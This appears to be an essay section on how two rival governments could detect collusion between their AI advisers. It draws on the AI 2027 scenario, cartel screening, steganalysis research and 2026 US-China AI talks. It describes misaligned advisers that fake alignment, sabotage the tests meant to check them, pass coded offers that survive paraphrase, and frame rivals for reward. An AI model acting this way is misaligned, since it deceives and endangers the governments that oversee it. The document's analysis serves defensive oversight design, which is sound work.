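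However, the test would probably miss the offer in AI 2027's slowdown ending. DeepCent-2 makes the offer in euphemisms, and a good paraphrase would preserve their meaning. Safer-4 also understands them without any earlier arrangement, so a fresh copy presumably would too. Among other weaknesses, Denamganaï acknowledges that the method cannot detect codes that depend on meaning and that a convention carried by shared weights would shrink the gap. In the experiment, a script wrote the coded messages, and the colluders did not expect a test.

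### Links between the two advisers' behaviour

Competition authorities look for cartels by screening bids and prices for patterns that independent firms would rarely produce, such as rivals taking turns to win contracts. A government could compare its adviser's recommendations with the rival's behaviour in the same way. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a screen for agents that work for different organisations, none of which can look inside the others' models. The screen measures how closely an agent's output is linked to the outcome that matters, such as who wins a contract, and whether the link disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled. It also looks for unusual wording, timing and use of tools. It combines these measures into a score that triggers an alarm, with the threshold set so that false alarms occur in 1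 or 0.1 per cent of cases. The paper's results are placeholders for measurements still to come, so nobody yet knows how well the screen works.

A link between two advisers' advice is easier to find than to explain. Suppose each adviser sharply changes its advice in 5 weeks out of 100, and four of those weeks are the same. If the timing were random, the chance of at least four weeks coinciding would be about 1 in 158,000. But both advisers follow the same news, and a few missile tests could explain all four. An arms race also ties each side's advice to the other's without any pact. Officials would have to allow for every event that both advisers knew about, and their best source on those events might be their own adviser.

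A pact may also need very little communication. Ghanem argues that an outside detector can do no better than chance when hidden communication falls below a certain rate. A cartel that sets a new price every week has to keep communicating, but two advisers that have agreed to encourage an arms race can continue without further communication. A government working alone also has complete records for only one of the two advisers. It can see what its own adviser wrote, when, and with which tools, but it can see only what the rival government shares or publishes about the other adviser, or what spies obtain.

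## What the two governments could find out only by comparing notes

If two AI advisers make a secret deal, each government holds the records of only one of them. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Beijing can read what its adviser, DeepCent-2, wrote, but only Washington can find out how its own adviser, Safer-4, understood it. The best evidence against a government's adviser may be in its rival's files. The rival may prefer not to share it, and a government that does receive it has good reason to doubt it. In the scenario, Beijing dismisses a true warning about DeepCent-2 in June 2028, and in July Washington learns that DeepCent-2 has confessed but does not tell Beijing.

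### The testing dispute

In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Safer-4 strongly suspects by the June summit that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats tell the Chinese delegation that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse. They could hardly have agreed, because anyone with the weights can run the model, and the United States had been launching cyberattacks on China's AI programme for months. In February, these attacks and China's precautions against them were slowing the programme by 40 per cent.

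The diplomats then offer a series of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own datacentres. Chinese leaders use older models to build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 might have sabotaged the tests, and how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those datacentres. The discussion makes no progress after that.

China had guarded against the Americans rigging the test, but not against its own model rigging the results. Suppose Beijing initially estimates a 30 per cent chance that DeepCent-2 is misaligned, and the test catches 90 per cent of misaligned models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of aligned ones. If nobody interferes, a pass should lower Beijing's estimate to about 4 per cent. If a misaligned DeepCent-2 could fix any result, it would always pass, while an aligned one would still fail 5 per cent of the time, so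 a pass would raise the estimate to about 31 per cent. If Beijing thinks it equally likely that a misaligned DeepCent-2 could or could not do this, a pass should lower the estimate only to 20 per cent. Beijing would have learned more by first moving the test to a building that DeepCent-2 had never guarded.

In a note to the July deal, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider another solution. The AIs might by then be able to build excellent lie detectors for humans, so White House officials could take a test to support their claim that DeepCent-2 had betrayed China. But China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might sabotage their own detector to make honest Americans look like liars. Even a working detector would show only that the officials believed the claim. They heard it from Safer-4, so they would pass even if Safer-4 had deceived them.

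### Why a true warning sounds like a ruse

In April 1941, two months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Winston Churchill warned Stalin that German tank divisions were moving into southern Poland, near the Soviet border. Britain badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war, so Stalin suspected a provocation. Churchill's information came from decoded German messages, but he attributed it to a "trusted agent" to protect the secret, so Stalin had no evidence he could check.

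Beijing is in a similar position in 2028. Washington would gain if China switched off its best model, whether or not the model was misaligned, so the value of Washington's warning depends on how often Washington would give it if it were false. Suppose again that Beijing starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that its model is misaligned, and that Washington would give a true warning 90 per cent of the time. If Washington would give a false warning just as often, Beijing should ignore the warning. If Washington would give a false one half the time, Beijing's suspicion should rise to about 44 per cent, and if only one time in ten, to about 79 per cent.

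Washington could make its warning more believable by giving up what it would gain from a lie. It might offer to pause Safer-4 for as long as China needed to replace DeepCent-2, under inspection, so that a false alarm would not widen the American lead. The President in AI 2027 has chosen to race, so he is unlikely to make this offer.

He could also send evidence that Beijing can check. Once DeepCent-2 had made contact, Safer-4 could ask it to prove its good faith by putting an odd phrase, chosen by American officials, into a speech it was drafting for a Chinese minister. Washington would give Beijing the phrase beforehand in a sealed envelope. If the minister read it out, Chinese officials would have evidence that someone in their government was taking requests from Washington. They would still have to rule out a human spy in the minister's office. DeepCent-2 might also refuse to take the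 risk.

The argument so far assumes that Washington wants to be believed, but in July it does better by keeping quiet. Before either government knew whose adviser would turn disloyal, both would have to promise to report such offers. Suppose each side has a 20 per cent chance of being the only one betrayed by its adviser, in which case it would lose 100 and its rival would gain 40. Each then expects to lose 12 on balance (0.2 × 40 − 0.2 × 100), so both would benefit from a promise that prevented these betrayals. Once Washington is confident that its own AI is loyal, it expects only the gain and has no selfish reason to make that promise.

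### Exchanging the advice

The two governments could also compare what their advisers have told them. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 warns American commanders that China is preparing the means for a nuclear first strike, and the Chinese AIs say much the same about America. Each government knows what it is building, so it can best judge the claims the rival's adviser makes about it. If Beijing saw Agent-5's warnings, it could point out the false ones.

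Beijing would deny true warnings about its weapons as well as false ones, so its denials would be convincing only where it could let American officials visit a site and see that the weapons weren't there. The two governments would also have to compare notes early, before the arms race had made both advisers' warnings true.

Sharing advice also gives away secrets. A memo about Chinese missiles could reveal what American satellites and spies can see. A memo about negotiations might be worse. If it advised the President to accept as little as 40 per cent of a disputed resource, Beijing would offer 40. The governments could limit the exchange to advice at least six months old, but in the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5's copies do about a century of work in that time. A better arrangement might be for a small panel of people from a neutral country to read both sets of papers and report only the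 contradictions, though both governments would have to trust the panel with their secrets.

Comparing notes would be most useful, and most embarrassing, if each adviser had told its own leaders that the treaty was meant to trick the rival. Either government's leaders could reveal that both advisers were lying by telling the other side what their own adviser had said, but they would have to admit that they had planned to cheat.

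### Human channels and readable records

When the Americans give their warning in June, some of them are wearing earpieces connected to Safer-4. The Chinese cannot tell whether the diplomats are giving their own judgement or repeating what an AI tells them, and their own laptops are connected to the model under suspicion. A separate channel in which no AI drafts, translates or carries the messages would remove at least this doubt.

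The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 worked much like this. Each side sent text in its own language for the other to translate. Human translation would also disrupt any hidden code that depended on exact wording, though a euphemism could survive it. The officials would need to know each other before a crisis and keep the equipment off networks that an adviser guards. Even then, they could pass on only what humans knew, and in June 2028 the Americans have little evidence beyond Safer-4's own statements.

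Governments that let their AIs bargain directly could require a full record in ordinary language. Each government would keep its own copy where no adviser could edit it, and officials would compare the copies. A sentence that appeared in only one copy would be evidence of tampering.

People also have to be able to read the record. Ten officials who split it up and each read 250 words a minute for six hours a day could get through three million words in a little over three days. The governments could limit their AIs to that pace, although reading a clause is much easier than seeing what it would allow. DeepCent-2 would not put its secret offer in the official record. But if the two governments banned all other contact, any private message between the AIs would be a breach, and investigators could prove it without deciphering the message.

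### Outside testers and inspectors

Since neither government trusts the other's tests, they might ask a third party to examine both advisers. The testers would need the advisers' weights, or at least supervised access to them, in a building that neither adviser had ever controlled. They would also need tools that can examine a superintelligent AI, and the two rival countries are the ones best able to supply them.

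The testers would also have to agree on what counts as a pass. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe alignment in 2028 as a young science with no settled standards, where it is easy to find an expert who will call almost any method safe. If each government could choose its own expert, both advisers would probably pass.

Six large American technology companies promised the White House in December that they would each hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They also agreed to publish a plan for monitoring their models' alignment in critical areas. This could help Washington check its own advisers, but an auditor paid by an American company would not reassure Beijing.

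Arms inspectors avoid much of this difficulty by checking things they can see. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles and monitored a missile plant in each country from outside. The treaty banned the whole class of missiles, which made their job easier because any missile of that class they found was a violation. Inspectors of AI could count chips, read electricity meters, confirm that technicians had cut the cables between datacentres, and check that a weapon would not fire until two people had turned keys. They could not see a model's goals, so a treaty would be safer if none of its terms depended on them.

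Consensus-1 fails this standard because the whole treaty depends on its goals. Either government could block it by refusing to install any enforcement system the advisers had designed. But a government that refused alone might lose the peace treaty too, and leaders close to war would be reluctant to risk that. Both would find it easier to refuse if they had agreed beforehand to have people design the enforcement, even if that made the treaty slower and narrower.

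### Paying one AI to expose the other

Competition authorities break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. The US Justice Department has offered leniency to companies since 1978, but few came forward until 1993, when it guaranteed immunity to the first company that reported a cartel before an investigation began. The department later said applications had risen from about one a year to more than one a month. The guarantee works partly by making each member afraid that another will confess first.

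Two governments could make a similar offer to their advisers. In the earlier example, however, the pact was worth about 25 per cent of everything to DeepCent-2, while informing on Agent-5 had only a 24 per cent chance of success, because it took four steps, each with a 70 per cent chance. On those numbers, even a reward of the entire universe would not make informing the better choice.

If the governments agreed in advance how to check an accusation, and this raised each step's chance of success to 90 per cent, informing would succeed about 66 per cent of the time, and DeepCent-2 would accept a reward of 38 per cent. If it also saw a 40 per cent risk that Agent-5 was about to inform on it, staying in the pact would be worth only 15 per cent, and it would accept a reward of 23 per cent. Making accusations easier to check therefore matters more than making the reward bigger. These rewards are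 still absurdly large for an AI that wants the universe. An AI with more modest goals might settle for a promise to preserve its weights and let it do some research.

Leniency for advisers would be harder to run than leniency for companies:

- **Payment:** The Justice Department can offer immunity to any company it could prosecute. The AI best placed to help Beijing runs on American computers, so Beijing could not reward it without Washington's consent.
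- **Trust:** Companies can rely on lawyers, courts and the department's past record. An AI has only the word of a government that would probably like to delete it once it has confessed. If the government did so, other AIs would have little reason to come forward.
- **False accusations:** An AI could frame its rival to collect the reward. Governments should pay only for evidence that humans can check, such as the location of a hidden datacentre, or a key to a code that also makes sense of messages the informer has never seen.

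The informer may also be misaligned. A company that confesses to collusion can go back to selling its products, but a government that rewarded DeepCent-2 by keeping it as an adviser would repeat the mistake of trusting it.

### What Washington and Beijing have set up

In September 2026, after President Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. China's commerce ministry said the first session had already taken place that month as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

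In a November speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the channel as a way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. It adds that public statements don't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

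Outside experts raised similar questions before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. Beijing would have the same trouble deciding whether to trust an American warning about its AI adviser.

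After the summit, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

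News coverage up to early December does not seem to mention a separate November session of the dialogue. Before the summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The new channel could also disappear. An earlier AI dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in 2023 but still made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A human channel is of little use against collusion if leaders close it whenever relations deteriorate, because that is when they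 are most likely to believe an adviser's warnings about the enemy.

None of these public statements mentions AI advisers or collusion between them. A government that caught its own adviser making secret offers could perhaps report this as an incident, if it were willing to admit it. The American warning of June 2028 would fit less well as an incident report, because it concerns the other side's model. The November understanding on military decisions would not stop a disloyal adviser, because a president who orders an attack based on the adviser's false intelligence has still made the decision himself.
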